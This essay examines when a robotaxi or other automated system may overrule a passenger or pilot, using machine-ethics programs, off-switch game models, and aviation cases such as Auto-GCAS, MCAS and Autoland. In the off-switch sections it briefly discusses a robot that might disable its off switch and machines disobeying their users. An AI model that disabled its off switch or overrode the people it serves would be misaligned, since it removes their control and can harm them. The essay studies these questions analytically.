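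Refusing help is too common to be treated as a sign of confusion. *Patients Refusing Prehospital Transport Are Increasingly Likely to Be Geriatric* notes that many studies put the share of emergency patients who refuse treatment at between 5% and 15%. Their reasons include cost and feeling that they need no more care. *Emergency Transport Refusal during the Early Stages of the COVID-19 Pandemic*, which covers 612,681 ambulance cases in a South Korean province, reports a refusal rate of 6.7% before the pandemic and 8.2% early in it. The rate was higher among patients whose mental status was normal. This doesn't prove that confused people refuse less often, since crews may take them to hospital without recording a refusal, but it doesn't support the idea that people who refuse are confused.

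A simple calculation also shows that most refusals can come from capable passengers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 of every 1,000 passengers with chest pain lack capacity and that all 50 refuse to go to hospital. If only one in ten of the other 950 refuses, that adds 95 refusals, and capable passengers account for about two-thirds of the total. Their share would be even higher if, more realistically, some of the 50 agreed to go.

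Some refusals turn out badly, but a bad outcome does not by itself show that the person lacked capacity. *A patient-safety and professional perspective on non-conveyance in ambulance care*, a systematic review, includes a 1998 American study that followed 431 patients whom ambulances had not taken to hospital. Ten called again within 48 hours, of whom four were admitted and one died. In *Refusal of Emergency Medical Transport After a Fall*, Barr, Selman and colleagues (2025) analysed 116 patients in New Jersey and found that 47 called again within 30 days.

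These results are a reason to warn people who refuse and to check on them later, but they do not show that the patients lacked the capacity to decide or that going to hospital would have helped. They also do not give the risk for a passenger with chest pain, since most of these patients had other complaints and an ambulance crew had already seen them.

A refusal can reasonably prompt the four questions, as long as some answers would let the passenger go home. The company should specify those answers in advance and publish how often it upholds a refusal after asking the questions. If it assessed 200 passengers who refused and found them all incapable, the assessment would be a sham. It would also treat a capable passenger worse than open hard paternalism would, because besides being taken somewhere against her will, she would have a false finding of incapacity on her record.

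Even an honest check will leave some cases undecided. Suppose the woman answers three of the questions well and the fourth badly, and the turn for the hospital is two streets away. The assistant has to act despite a doubt that more talking may not settle. An engineer who wants every car to treat that doubt the same way will be tempted to express it as a number.

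## Programs that weigh a person's autonomy against harm

Some researchers in machine ethics, the field that tries to give machines ethical principles to act on, have used numbers to weigh a person's autonomy against harm. Two of their programs decide when a car should take control from its driver. They compare what is at stake on each side in each case, so neither the driver's wishes nor safety always comes first.

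Both programs are early prototypes, which their designers tested on written cases and in a computer simulation. Both concern a driver who is steering, so they apply only indirectly to a robotaxi passenger. But a program needs an explicit rule, which makes it possible to check how much the driver's autonomy counts.

### Scoring the duties

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, built GenEth, a program that learns ethical rules from ethicists' verdicts. Their main example in *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) is assisted driving. They build on the philosopher W. D. Ross's idea of prima facie duties, each of which is binding unless another duty outweighs it. Ross's followers thought it was intuitively obvious which duty should prevail in a particular case, but they gave no general rule (Anderson and Anderson, 2015, *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior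 from Autonomous Systems*). GenEth looks for a rule that fits the ethicists' verdicts.

In the driving example, the driver is speeding, leaving her lane or about to hit something, and the car must either take control or leave her to drive. There are five duties:

1. preventing collisions
2. staying in the lane
3. respecting the driver's autonomy
4. keeping within the speed limit
5. preventing imminent harm to people

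Each action gets a positive score for each duty it satisfies, a negative score for each duty it violates and a zero for each duty that is not involved. An ethicist decides which action is better. The program then subtracts the worse action's scores from the better one's, and the five differences make up a case.

Suppose a driver is speeding to get her passenger to hospital, and the car can detect this from its GPS destination. Taking control scores (0, 0, −1, 1, −1), because it overrides the driver, brings the car back within the speed limit and delays the patient. Leaving her in control scores (0, 0, 1, −1, 1). The ethicist prefers to leave her in control, and subtracting the first set of scores from the second gives (0, 0, 2, −2, 2).

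In another case, a person is in front of the car. The driver cannot change lanes, has not begun to brake and will soon be unable to stop in time. Taking control scores (0, 0, −1, 0, 1) and leaving the driver in control scores (0, 0, 1, 0, −1). Taking control is the better action, so the case is recorded as the first set of scores minus the second, which is (0, 0, −2, 0, 2).

The program learned from six cases:

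| What the driver is doing | Better action | Collision | Lane | Autonomy | Speed | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving into a clear lane to avoid an object | Leave her in control | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Weaving in and out of her lane with nothing ahead | Take control | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Speeding to take a passenger to hospital | Leave her in control | 0 | 0 | 2 | −2 | 2 |
| Braking for a hay bale with a vehicle close behind | Take control | 1 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 4 |
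| Greatly exceeding the speed limit for no apparent reason | Take control | 0 | 0 | −2 | 4 | 0 |
| Failing to brake for a person ahead | Take control | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 2 |

Some of the scores are odd. Letting the driver hit the person ahead scores −1 for harm, while letting her brake for the hay bale, so that the vehicle behind runs into her, scores −2. The second outcome hardly seems worse. The scores make sense within each case but can't be compared between cases.

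### From verdicts to a rule

GenEth learns by inductive logic programming, a method that searches for a logical rule covering every correct example and no incorrect ones. The program creates incorrect examples by swapping the two actions in each case. It starts with a rule so loose that every action counts as at least as good as every other. Then it raises the minimum difference required between the two actions on each duty until the rule no longer covers the incorrect examples. If this also excludes a correct example, it adds an alternative clause to cover that example.

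After the first case, the rule is only that the better action may not be more than one point worse for autonomy. The weaving driver doesn't fit this, because the better action there is two points worse for autonomy, so the program adds a clause about staying in the lane. The hospital case changes nothing, since the rule already gives the right answer. After all six cases, one action ranks above another if it meets at least one of these conditions:

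- It is at least one point better for staying in the lane.
- It is at least one point better for preventing collisions.
- It is at least one point better for preventing harm.
- It is at least one point better for keeping within the speed limit, and no more than one point worse for preventing harm.
- It is no more than one point worse for staying in the lane, autonomy, the speed limit and preventing harm.

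The fourth condition shows what the program learned from the hospital case. Slowing the driver down would score two points higher on obeying the speed limit but two points lower on preventing harm, so it does not qualify.

A rule in this form lets an investigator see which condition led the car to act and trace that condition back to the cases behind it. The program can also detect when two cases have identical scores but opposite verdicts, a conflict that a committee discussing the cases one at a time might never notice. The ethicist then has to correct a verdict, add a duty or widen the scale of scores.

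### The test with five ethicists

Anderson and Anderson checked the rules with what they call an Ethical Turing Test, which compares a program's answers to dilemmas with those of ethicists. Five ethicists answered 28 multiple-choice questions about medication reminders, patients who refuse treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. The program's answers matched theirs in 123 of 140 cases, or about 88%. On every question, most of the ethicists agreed with the program.

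This evidence is weaker than it sounds. One of the five ethicists worked on the project and agreed with the program every time. Without that ethicist, the figure is 95 out of 112, or about 85%. The program had also learned from about 60% of the cases in the test, including six of the eight about driving. The two new driving cases involved a driver slightly over the speed limit and another hay bale, so we can learn little from the test about how the driving rule handles unfamiliar situations.

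The ethicists disagreed most about whether a health care worker should try again to change the mind of a patient who has refused treatment or accept the decision as final. That question is the closest to the case of the woman with chest pain, though it concerns only persuasion. Anderson and Anderson say that machines should not make decisions on which ethicists genuinely disagree. By that standard, no program should decide whether to overrule her.

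Hooker and Kim (2018), in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, object that a machine may sometimes have to choose, and that not choosing is also a choice. They are right about a car, which has to go somewhere or stop. But if there are ten minutes to decide, as there may be for the woman, the car can leave the decision to a person. The objection is stronger when there is little time, as when a driver is about to hit someone.

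They also doubt that ethicists' intuitions are good enough to train a machine, because studies have found that irrelevant details can sway people's moral judgements. Their evidence that ethicists do no better is indirect. They acknowledge in a footnote that the review they cite examined whether ethicists act on their moral beliefs, not their intuitions about cases.

### How much autonomy counts

Autonomy prevails in only two of the six cases. When the driver changes lanes to avoid an object, no other duty favours taking control. When she speeds to the hospital, preventing harm is also a reason to leave her in control. In the other four cases, autonomy conflicts with at least one other duty and is outweighed.

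The learned rule's condition about harm sets no limit on the loss of autonomy, so taking control qualifies whenever it scores at least one point better on preventing harm. If the difference is exactly one point and nothing else is at stake, leaving the driver in control also qualifies, under the last condition, and the two actions tie. If the difference is two points or more, the driver loses control however high an ethicist scores her autonomy, even though the rule was supposed to weigh autonomy against harm.

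The rule can also rank each of two actions above the other. Suppose a driver leaves her lane to avoid a person lying in the road, and taking control would mean steering back towards that person. Compared with leaving the driver in control, taking control might score (0, 2, −2, 0, −4). Taking control is better for staying in the lane, so it meets the first condition. Leaving the driver in control is better for preventing harm, so it meets the third. GenEth treats actions that outrank each other as equally good, and Anderson and Anderson would let a system choose any of the actions tied at the top of its ranking. A car that followed the rule could therefore steer into the person.

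The same thing happens if a driver is about to hit an empty parked car. Taking control would prevent a collision, but none of the six cases involved a collision that endangered nobody, and the last condition doesn't mention collisions, so letting her hit the car also qualifies.

Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that a rule learned from so few cases can't cover everything, and they expect more cases to refine it. If an ethicist gave the obvious verdict about the person in the road, the program would change the rule to fit, but someone has to think of that case before a car encounters it.

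A simple points system would avoid both mistakes. It would count each point for collisions, lane and harm twice and each point for autonomy and speed once, then add them up. The totals match all six verdicts. The car would also leave the driver in control when she steers round the person, and take control when she is about to hit the parked car. Anderson and Anderson rejected fixed weights because they had proved in earlier work that weights cannot capture how duties interact. That may be true in other domains, but these six cases don't require anything more complicated.

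Many other sets of weights would fit the six cases. But in every set, a point for staying in the lane has to count for more than a point for autonomy, because the ethicist judged that the car should take control from a driver who was weaving with nothing in front of her. Someone who thought the car should warn the driver first would end up with a different rule.

### A refusal as a score

None of the six cases includes a spoken refusal. Suppose the five duties also applied to passengers, and the woman with chest pain has clearly said, "Take me home." Driving her to the hospital would be two points worse for autonomy, and the lane, the speed limit and collisions would not affect the choice. Under the rule, the car takes her home if the ethicist thinks the detour would not prevent any harm. If the ethicist scores the detour one point better for preventing harm, the options tie, and at two points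 better, the car goes to the hospital.

With a two-point difference, the woman's case has the same scores, (0, 0, −2, 0, 2), as the case of the driver who has not braked for a person ahead. But that driver is about to kill someone else, probably without having seen them, while the woman has heard the warning and risks only her own life. The scores leave out both differences because one duty covers harm to anyone and another covers every kind of interference with autonomy.

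GenEth could learn the difference if ethicists said that the woman's refusal should stand. The program would detect cases with identical scores but opposite verdicts, and the ethicists could add a duty to respect considered refusals. Or they could score a clear refusal as two points for autonomy instead of one. Going home would then be four points better for autonomy, and the program might learn that an advantage of three points is enough. Unless another case set a limit, that condition would apply however great the danger. The program can therefore end up following Millar's view or the hard paternalist's, depending on the verdicts people give it, so it can't help them choose between the two.

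Unlike the driving rule, the rule from earlier medical work depends on whether a patient's decision is fully autonomous. In *MedEthEx*, Anderson et al. describe a prototype adviser for health care workers that learned from cases in which duties conflict. According to Hooker and Kim, the resulting rule was to challenge a patient's decision if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either cause harm or sacrifice a large benefit. This is close to soft paternalism, though someone still has to judge how autonomous the decision is, for instance with the four questions about capacity.

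Anderson and Anderson also imagine a care-home robot, EthEl, that reminds a resident to take a medicine that would make him more comfortable. He is busy talking and says he will take it later. The robot accepts this because respecting his autonomy outweighs a small benefit. Later, when he will soon be in a lot of pain without the medicine, it reminds him again and explains why. He still ignores it, so it tells a nurse. Even when preventing harm takes priority, the robot does not force him to take anything. The equivalent in a robotaxi would be to bring a nurse into the call without changing the destination.

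### Autonomy without a score

Hooker and Kim think programs should not score autonomy at all. They imagine a company that could please 10,000 shareholders by sending an unjustly accused manager to prison. To prevent this, they argue, the program would have to score the violation of her autonomy at −10,001, although −2 would be enough if there were only one shareholder. This objection assumes that the program adds up benefits, which GenEth does not do. GenEth could learn a condition that rules out serious violations whatever the benefit. But the driving rule has no such condition, so their underlying worry is justified.

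They would instead ask whether an action interferes with someone's plan, and plans usually have conditions. If a pedestrian means to cross when no cars are coming, pulling her out of the way of a car she has not noticed does not interfere with her plan, much as in Mill's example of the man at the bridge. By the same reasoning, braking for a driver who has not seen the person ahead does not violate her autonomy, and GenEth is wrong to count it as a loss of autonomy.

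This account explains the woman's different answers. "I'd go if I thought it was my heart" is a plan with a condition, whereas "I'll take the chance" is a plan that the detour clearly interferes with. The account also fits informed consent, because a passenger who has agreed in advance to a detour in certain circumstances has made that exception part of her plan. The drawback is that the company has to know her plan, and usually it can only find out by asking her.

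### A program that reads only the road

The other program, from Narayanan's (2019) *When is it right and good for an intelligent autonomous vehicle to take over control*, uses fuzzy logic instead of learning from ethicists' verdicts. Narayanan argues that people who assign values to ethical features may pass on their own biases, and that methods like GenEth's cannot easily handle missing or inexact information. In fuzzy logic, a statement can be partly true. In the paper's example, a speed up to 40 mph is entirely low risk, one above 80 mph is entirely high risk, and 60 mph is half of each.

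Narayanan's system has two reasoners and a controller that combines their results. One reasoner classifies taking control as right or wrong, which Narayanan links to duty. The other classifies it as good or bad, which is supposed to reflect the effect on the driver's autonomy. Both use the distance to the vehicle in front, the position in the lane and the speed. If all three are high risk, the reasoners classify taking control as right and good, and if all three are low risk, they classify it as wrong and bad. The controller favours taking control when it is both right and good, and opposes it when it is both wrong and bad.

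Each rule is only as true as its least true part. Suppose the distance and lane readings are entirely high risk, and the speed is 70 mph, which counts as three-quarters high risk. Then "taking control is right" is three-quarters true. The system converts this into a number between 1 and 10, and does the same for good and bad. The controller then produces a final number. If it is below 5, there is no ethical reason to take control. If it is at least 5 but below 6, the case is a grey area. If it is 6 or above, the car should take control.

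Narayanan ran a simulation in which the three readings rose and fell in repeated cycles. Of the 308 samples, 227 gave no reason to take control, 20 fell in the grey area and 61, or 19.8%, supported taking control. This percentage doesn't indicate how often a real car would take over, since the cycles were artificial. It also isn't a share of the simulated time, because the software sampled more often when conditions were changing quickly.

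A separate learning program then turned the samples into rules. One rule favours taking control when the distance risk is between 5 and 10, the lane risk is between about 8 and 10, the speed is above about 66 mph, and both reasoners give high scores. The rules classified all the samples correctly, including those held back for testing. But Narayanan's own system supplied the correct answers, so this shows only that the rules reproduce the system, not that the system is right about when to take control.

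Both reasoners use only distance, lane and speed, so nothing the driver says can change the verdict, even if she shouts that she is trying to get away from a lorry or that her passenger is bleeding. GenEth could at least use the hospital in the GPS. Narayanan's "respect for autonomy" is a second measure of danger, because the reasoner that is supposed to consider autonomy has no information of its own. In the paper's list of settings, both reasoners divide the readings into high and low risk in the same way, apart from what looks like a misprint, and differ only in how they turn the result into a score.

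The program also handles mixed risks poorly, because each rule requires all three readings to agree. Neither rule applies to a driver who follows a lorry much too closely at 90 mph but stays in her lane, so she falls in the grey area. A driver who weaves just behind another car at 35 mph falls there too.

Narayanan suggests using the same rules to decide when a car that has taken over should return control. Once the readings return to low risk, it should do so out of respect for the driver's autonomy. But if she has fainted, the readings could return to low risk because the car is driving well, and it would then hand control back while she was still unconscious. Narayanan says he chose the settings only for demonstration and that designers can add other inputs. Even so, a working version would need to detect whether the driver is fit to drive, and to respect her autonomy it would also have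 to take account of what she says.

### Later work

GenEth does not seem to have led to a driving system. Anderson and Anderson (2018) published a journal version of their paper, *GenEth*, but the project's website, Machine Ethics, dates the program to 2012–14 and lists no driving project among the later ones. Work on medical advice has continued with *METHAD*, in which Meier, Hein and colleagues present an algorithm that advises on a range of moral dilemmas in medical institutions. A doctor decides whether to follow the advice, so a mistake is easier to catch than one made by a car that acts by itself.

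*The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) proposes training part of a self-driving car's software on the preferences of ordinary people instead of ethicists, using a method that AI companies use to refine chatbots. One version tries to minimise casualties, and the other forbids using people as mere instruments, whatever the outcome. The first would favour taking the woman to hospital. The second gives a less obvious answer, because a detour for her own sake does not use her for anyone else's benefit. People might also approve of overruling other passengers but object to being overruled themselves, and a program trained on their preferences would learn whichever attitude the questions brought out.

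Other researchers compare language models with human judges, much as the Ethical Turing Test did with GenEth. *Are LLMs complicated ethical dilemma analyzers?* (2025) uses expert opinions on 51 cases about scientific research and professional integrity. *Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics* (2025) uses cases about patient autonomy, which are closer to the woman's situation. But high agreement would not show that a model can recognise a considered refusal in a moving car, because a written case already contains the facts the assistant would have to find out.

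Some projects have people write or check the rules. *Mind the Gaps* (2025) translates rules from the UK Highway Code into logic that both human and automated drivers can follow. This works because the traffic rules are already written down, but no comparable code covers overruling a passenger. In *Principles2Plan* (2025), a language model drafts ethical rules for a task and explains them. Users then correct the rules, rate the importance of each ethical feature from 1 to 5 and check the resulting code. A robotaxi company could do the same and publish the rating it gave to a passenger's refusal.

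*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) asked academic experts to review a care robot's rules and say whether any were missing. One proposed changing the first rule to better support the user's autonomy. Such a review can find gaps that a test of agreement would miss. Reviewers of GenEth's driving rule, for example, might have asked what happens when the driver objects.

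These programs still need an estimate of the danger. Anderson and Anderson leave other parts of the system to determine how likely a score is to be correct. When a driver has not braked for a person ahead, the car's sensors can often supply a good estimate. For the woman with chest pain, the right harm score may be two points if the cause is her heart and zero if it is indigestion. GenEth's rule would take her to hospital in the first case and home in the second. The company has to decide whose estimate of the harm to use before comparing that harm with her autonomy.

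## Whether the person or the machine judges better in an emergency

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues introduced a simple model, the off-switch game, in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) to study when an AI system would let people turn it off. The same reasoning applies to whether a car should do what its passenger says or follow its own estimate of what is good for her. The model assumes that the machine's only aim is the person's good, so their interests never conflict. They disagree only when one of them is mistaken about what would be good for her.

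### The off-switch game

A robot is considering an action and does not know how much it would be worth to the person it serves. Call that value *U*, which may be positive or negative. The robot has three options:

1. It can act at once, which gives her *U*.
2. It can switch itself off, which gives her 0.
3. It can tell her what it proposes and wait, and she then lets it go ahead or switches it off.

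Suppose she always knows what is good for her. She lets the robot act when *U* is positive and switches it off when *U* is negative, so waiting gets her the good outcomes without the bad ones. Waiting is never worse than the other two options, and it is strictly better whenever the action could turn out either way. This is true even if the robot estimates that harm is very unlikely, because the model has no penalty for waiting. Her decision gives the robot extra information, which without such a penalty cannot make a well-made choice worse on average.

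A self-driving car has less reason to wait for its passenger's decision if she makes mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a car taking a toddler alone to preschool, and say it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch, because it is clear what the car should do and the toddler could not tell whether the car was doing it badly. They add that this argument would not apply to an adult with a physical disability, whose reasoning is as good as anyone's.

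They also work out the advantage of waiting, Δ, for a person who sometimes chooses wrongly, mostly when little is at stake. If the robot's uncertainty about *U* follows a bell curve, then

Δ = *σ*²E[*π*′] − |*μ*|Pr(*C*).

Here *μ* is the value the robot expects from the action and *σ*² is the variance of its estimate. E[*π*′] measures how much more likely she becomes to allow the action as its value rises, and so how strongly her choices follow her interests. Pr(*C*) is the probability that she reverses what the robot would have done. The first term is the gain from what she knows, and the second is the loss there would be if her decisions were random. The case for waiting rather than acting is therefore stronger when the robot's estimate is less certain and her choices follow her interests more closely.

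Designers could prevent overconfidence by making a robot uncertain about everything, but a robotaxi that checked every turn with its passenger would be of little use.

### A worked example

Suppose the car's software gives a 70% probability that taking the woman with chest pain to hospital is worth +10 to her, and a 30% probability that it is worth −10. Taking her home is worth 0. These numbers are invented. If the car diverts whatever she says, the expected value is

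0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4.

If it does as she says instead, the result depends on how often she is right. Let *r* be the probability that she chooses correctly, and assume it is the same whether or not she needs the hospital. When the diversion would help, she accepts it with probability *r*, which contributes 7*r*. When it would harm her, she mistakenly accepts it with probability 1 − *r*, which contributes −3(1 − *r*). The total is

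7*r* − 3(1 − *r*) = 10*r* − 3.

This is more than 4 when *r* is above 0.7, so the car should defer to the passenger if she is more likely than its software to be right.

Deferring to the passenger and overruling her lead to different outcomes only when she refuses a diversion, and her refusal is evidence that it would not help. If the car initially estimates a 70% chance that diverting would help, and passengers judge correctly with probability *r* = 0.8, then out of 100 such passengers 14 refuse a diversion that would help them and 24 refuse one that would not. After a refusal, the probability that the diversion would help is therefore 14 in 38, or about 37%. A program that still used 70% after she refused would be miscalculating, regardless of its designers' views on autonomy.

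So far, overruling her has had no cost of its own. Suppose it costs 5 to act against her stated wish. She refuses with probability 0.7(1 − *r*) + 0.3*r*, or 0.7 − 0.4*r*, so diverting regardless is now worth

4 − 5(0.7 − 0.4*r*) = 0.5 + 2*r*.

Deferring is better when 10*r* − 3 > 0.5 + 2*r*, which means when *r* is above about 0.44. The car would then follow a passenger whose judgement was slightly worse than tossing a coin. The threshold depends on the charge as follows:

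| Charge for acting against her wish | How often she must be right for the car to defer |
|---|---|
| 0 | more than 70% |
| 2 | more than 61% |
| 5 | more than 44% |
| 8 | more than 21% |
| 10 | the car always defers |

A charge of 10 equals the diversion's maximum value, so nothing can justify overruling her. Someone who thinks a capable person's refusal is final would set the charge at least that high, and a hard paternalist would set it low. As with GenEth, people have to supply the number.

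A charge that protects her when the stakes are equal may do little when her life is at risk. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the pain comes from her heart, and the diversion is worth 1,000 if it does and −10 if it doesn't. With no charge, the car should defer only if she is right more than about 92% of the time, and a charge of 5 lowers this threshold only to about 88%. The charge has to be comparable to the value of a life for her refusal to count for much in this calculation.

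### What the example takes for granted

The example depends above all on the 70% being well founded. If the diversion would help only 40% of such passengers, diverting regardless is worth −2, not 4. If the woman is right 60% of the time and there is no charge, the software has the car overrule her because 60% is less than the 70% it assumes. She then loses 2 on average, whereas she would have lost nothing if the car had deferred to her. The calculation does not reveal this error. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) states that the robot's probabilities are its subjective beliefs, and such beliefs can be badly wrong. Slavkovik and colleagues also point out that a machine is sometimes wrong to decline an order, and that people should then not accept its refusal.

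A company can check its software's estimates of how likely a passenger is to need the hospital. Of the passengers given a 70% probability, about 70% should turn out to need it. But the company would have to find out what happened to these passengers afterwards, including those who went home, and serious emergencies may be too rare for it to check the estimates quickly. No robotaxi company is known to have made this check for chest pain.

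The assumption that she is equally reliable in both situations may also be false. A passenger who says "home" whatever is wrong with her is right in the 30% of cases in which the hospital would be a mistake. Since 0.3 is below 0.44, the car should overrule her according to the formula. But overruling her is worth 4 − 5 = −1, which is worse than taking her home. The formula fails here because it relies on her sometimes agreeing, in which case the car avoids the charge.

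The model also assumes that the machine's designers want only what is good for her, but a company worried about lawsuits may have other aims. The robot's only source of information in the model is her decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that a robot with other sources might have reason to disable its off switch, learn more and then decide. A robotaxi would do something similar if it kept driving towards the hospital while the assistant waited for a nurse to join the call.

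### When the program leaves something out

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives many orders and uses them to work out what its owner cares about. The paper proves that always obeying is the best policy only if the owner never makes a mistake. Otherwise, a robot with an accurate model of her can do better by sometimes disobeying. After enough orders, it follows only the ones that are best for her. In the paper's examples, a self-driving car should let its owner take over if the car is going too fast in the snow, but it should not let a child switch on manual driving by accident.

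Milli and colleagues then ran simulations in which the robot's model was wrong. Each robot chose among ten actions, whose value depended on features that mattered to its owner. Robots that also tracked irrelevant features still did better than a robot that always obeyed. Robots that were missing features disobeyed too often, and some did worse than if they had always obeyed.

This happens because an order looks like a mistake when the program lacks the feature that explains it. Suppose a program's calculation includes the woman's heart, the distance to the hospital and the length of the detour, but not her son, who is alone at home. The program finds no benefit to her in going home, so it treats "take me home" as an error. The more such reasons the designers have left out, the less rational passengers will seem. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should include too many features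 rather than too few, and that for now robots should err on the side of obedience.

They also suggest a way to detect missing features. It applies to a robot that infers its owner's preferences by finding the ones that would make her orders most probable. If its model is accurate, the robot should nearly always agree with her first order. Designers can therefore make it obey the first ten orders while it checks, for each one, whether it would have obeyed had that order come first. If it often would have disobeyed, they should keep it obedient. In simulations where features were missing, robots with this check did better than robots without it.

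A passenger will rarely have enough emergencies in robotaxis for the car to learn about her from them. But the company could record what its software would have chosen in real emergencies, without acting on it, and compare those choices with what passengers asked for. If they often differed, the company would have a reason to call those passengers, with their permission, and ask what the software had missed, since the disagreement alone would not show who was right.

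### When each knows something the other doesn't

The off-switch game assumes that the person knows everything relevant. In an emergency, the person and the machine usually each know something the other does not. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that the machine can then have good reason to act without asking, even if the person is perfectly rational and both want the same thing.

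Their example is a person who wants an AI assistant to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether its code is written for the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these values:

| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

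If the assistant always asks before running the code, without saying which kind it has, her best policy is to say yes only on version 2.0, which is worth 1 on average. They do better if the assistant runs old code at once and asks only about new code, which is worth 1.75. Old code can do little damage, so it isn't worth risking a mistaken no. Once she knows this policy, she can also infer from being asked that the code is new.

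Giving people more information does not guarantee that a well-designed machine will defer to them more. Garber and colleagues construct a similar example in which the person learns the full version number instead of just its first digit, and the assistant's best policy is to ask her less often.

But they also prove that if either side can tell the other everything it has observed, the other can safely make the decision alone. This supports leaving the decision to the woman with chest pain, because the assistant can tell her nearly everything the company knows in under a minute: the hospital is six minutes away, the pain might be her heart, and nobody can tell from the car. She would need much longer to explain her medical history, her fear of hospitals and what could happen at home if she doesn't return. The proof assumes that she reasons perfectly, so it does not apply if she is confused.

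### The jet that pulls up by itself

A fighter pilot can fly an undamaged plane into the ground because he has fainted, lost track of which way is up or concentrated too hard on a target. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, such crashes account for 75% of deaths among F-16 pilots. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) compares the plane's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it takes control from the pilot, rolls the wings level, pulls up at five times the force of gravity and then returns control.

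Engineers had first tried warning pilots that they were about to hit the ground. *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust* (Niedober, Ho and colleagues, 2014) gives three reasons why this was not enough: false alarms led pilots to turn the warnings off, pilots who had fainted or become disoriented could not respond, and others misread the warning or made the wrong manoeuvre. The rate of these crashes had not changed despite the addition of many ground warning systems.

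The designers also had to avoid taking over from a pilot who was flying low on purpose. In flight tests, pilots flew towards the ground, pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable, and rated their anxiety. The team found that an automatic recovery doesn't annoy pilots if it starts no more than about 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which a hard pull would clear the ground. A pilot who meant to pull up would nearly always have done so by then, and pilots are unlikely to intend to hit the ground, so the system rarely has to assess the pilot's plan.

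The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system has three priorities, in order: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and save the pilot. FAA VAIL Project explains that if it is unclear whether intervening would help, the system does nothing. A hard paternalist would reverse this order, but the system has still saved lives. Lockheed Martin credits it with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014, while Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. One of the pilots was a student who passed out in a hard turn. The plane levelled itself as he came round, and he then helped to pull it up.

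Such counts depend on what would have happened without the intervention. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* reports that the Air Force Safety Center counts three incidents involving the F-22, another fighter, as saves, while Lockheed Martin is sure of only one. The unconscious student is a clear case because he could not have pulled the jet up himself.

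According to NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, the test team first let pilots overpower the system at any time, because the pilots insisted on having final authority. Tests then showed that an input in the wrong direction lasting 0.3 seconds could make the plane lose hundreds of feet of altitude. The final design ignores the pilot's attempts to roll or turn during the recovery, although he can pull up harder. He can still cancel the recovery by pressing a paddle switch on the control stick or pushing the stick with 19 pounds of force. This protects him from his own reflexes while letting him refuse deliberately. The recovery also differs from a hospital diversion because he gets the plane back within seconds.

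### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both, a system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. Boeing had added MCAS to make the new model handle like older 737s when the nose was high. MCAS relied on a single sensor, which on both flights wrongly indicated that the nose was far too high.

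MCAS acted as if its estimate were certain, even though a single broken sensor could make it false. A second sensor on the other side of the plane gave a different reading, but MCAS did not compare the two. The pilots had better information because they had other instruments and could see or feel that the plane was diving.

Being able to cancel an automatic system is of little use if people don't know what they are cancelling or can't undo what it has already done. The pilots could interrupt MCAS by pressing the trim switches on the control column, but it started again a few seconds after they let go. They could also cut power to the motor with two switches between their seats. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, however, so the first crew did not know it existed. The second crew used the cutoff switches, but the plane was flying so fast that they could not move the tail surface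 back by hand.

Boeing's redesign compares both sensors, activates only once for each event and never pushes the nose down harder than the pilots can pull it up. In a position paper, the pilots' association ALPA Japan asks for something similar in all aircraft, so that crews can immediately undo any automatic change that affects the flight path. Auto-GCAS does not fully meet this standard while pulling up, but its paddle switch brings it close.

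### A plane that landed with two conscious pilots

Garmin's Autoland is for planes whose pilots can no longer fly them. It chooses an airport, flies there, lands and stops. It was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025 in Colorado, but AIN's *Garmin Autoland Logs First In-service Activation* (2025) reports that neither of the two pilots on board was incapacitated.

A Beechcraft King Air carrying no passengers lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet. The Air Current quotes the operator, Buffalo River Aviation, as saying that the plane's emergency descent mode and Autoland engaged automatically, as designed. At that height, people without oxygen can lose consciousness within minutes, and they may not notice that their thinking is getting worse. The pilots left the system in control, and it landed the plane safely.

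The operator told reporters that leaving Autoland on was a deliberate and conservative decision, according to AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision*. Autoland activated automatically, but the pilots still had their controls and, if the operator is right, chose to let it continue, so it did not overrule anyone. This is more like a robotaxi that turns towards a hospital and shows the passenger a large "continue home" button than one that ignores her instructions.

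The automated messages during the flight wrongly reported that the pilots were incapacitated. The error did little harm, because the system landed the plane well and the pilots wanted it to. The same error would be more troubling in a robotaxi. If the car reported a quiet passenger as unresponsive, an assistant relying on the report might presume her consent when she could give or refuse it herself. ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025) also cites the Federal Aviation Administration as saying that the pilot had lost communication with air traffic control. Radio silence was therefore poor evidence that nobody on board could fly.

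### Robotaxis that would not move

When a man attacked Doug Fulop's Waymo, the passengers had no controls, though they had information the car lacked: they could hear the man's threats. Waymo's assurance that passengers can always get out didn't help, because the attacker was trying to open the doors and Fulop judged it too dangerous to run. The Autopian reports that Waymo refused to move the car while the man stood close by and told Fulop he could not drive it himself. Fulop told a reporter, "This can't be the policy to be trapped there" (quoted in SFist, 2026), and has since stopped using Waymo at night.

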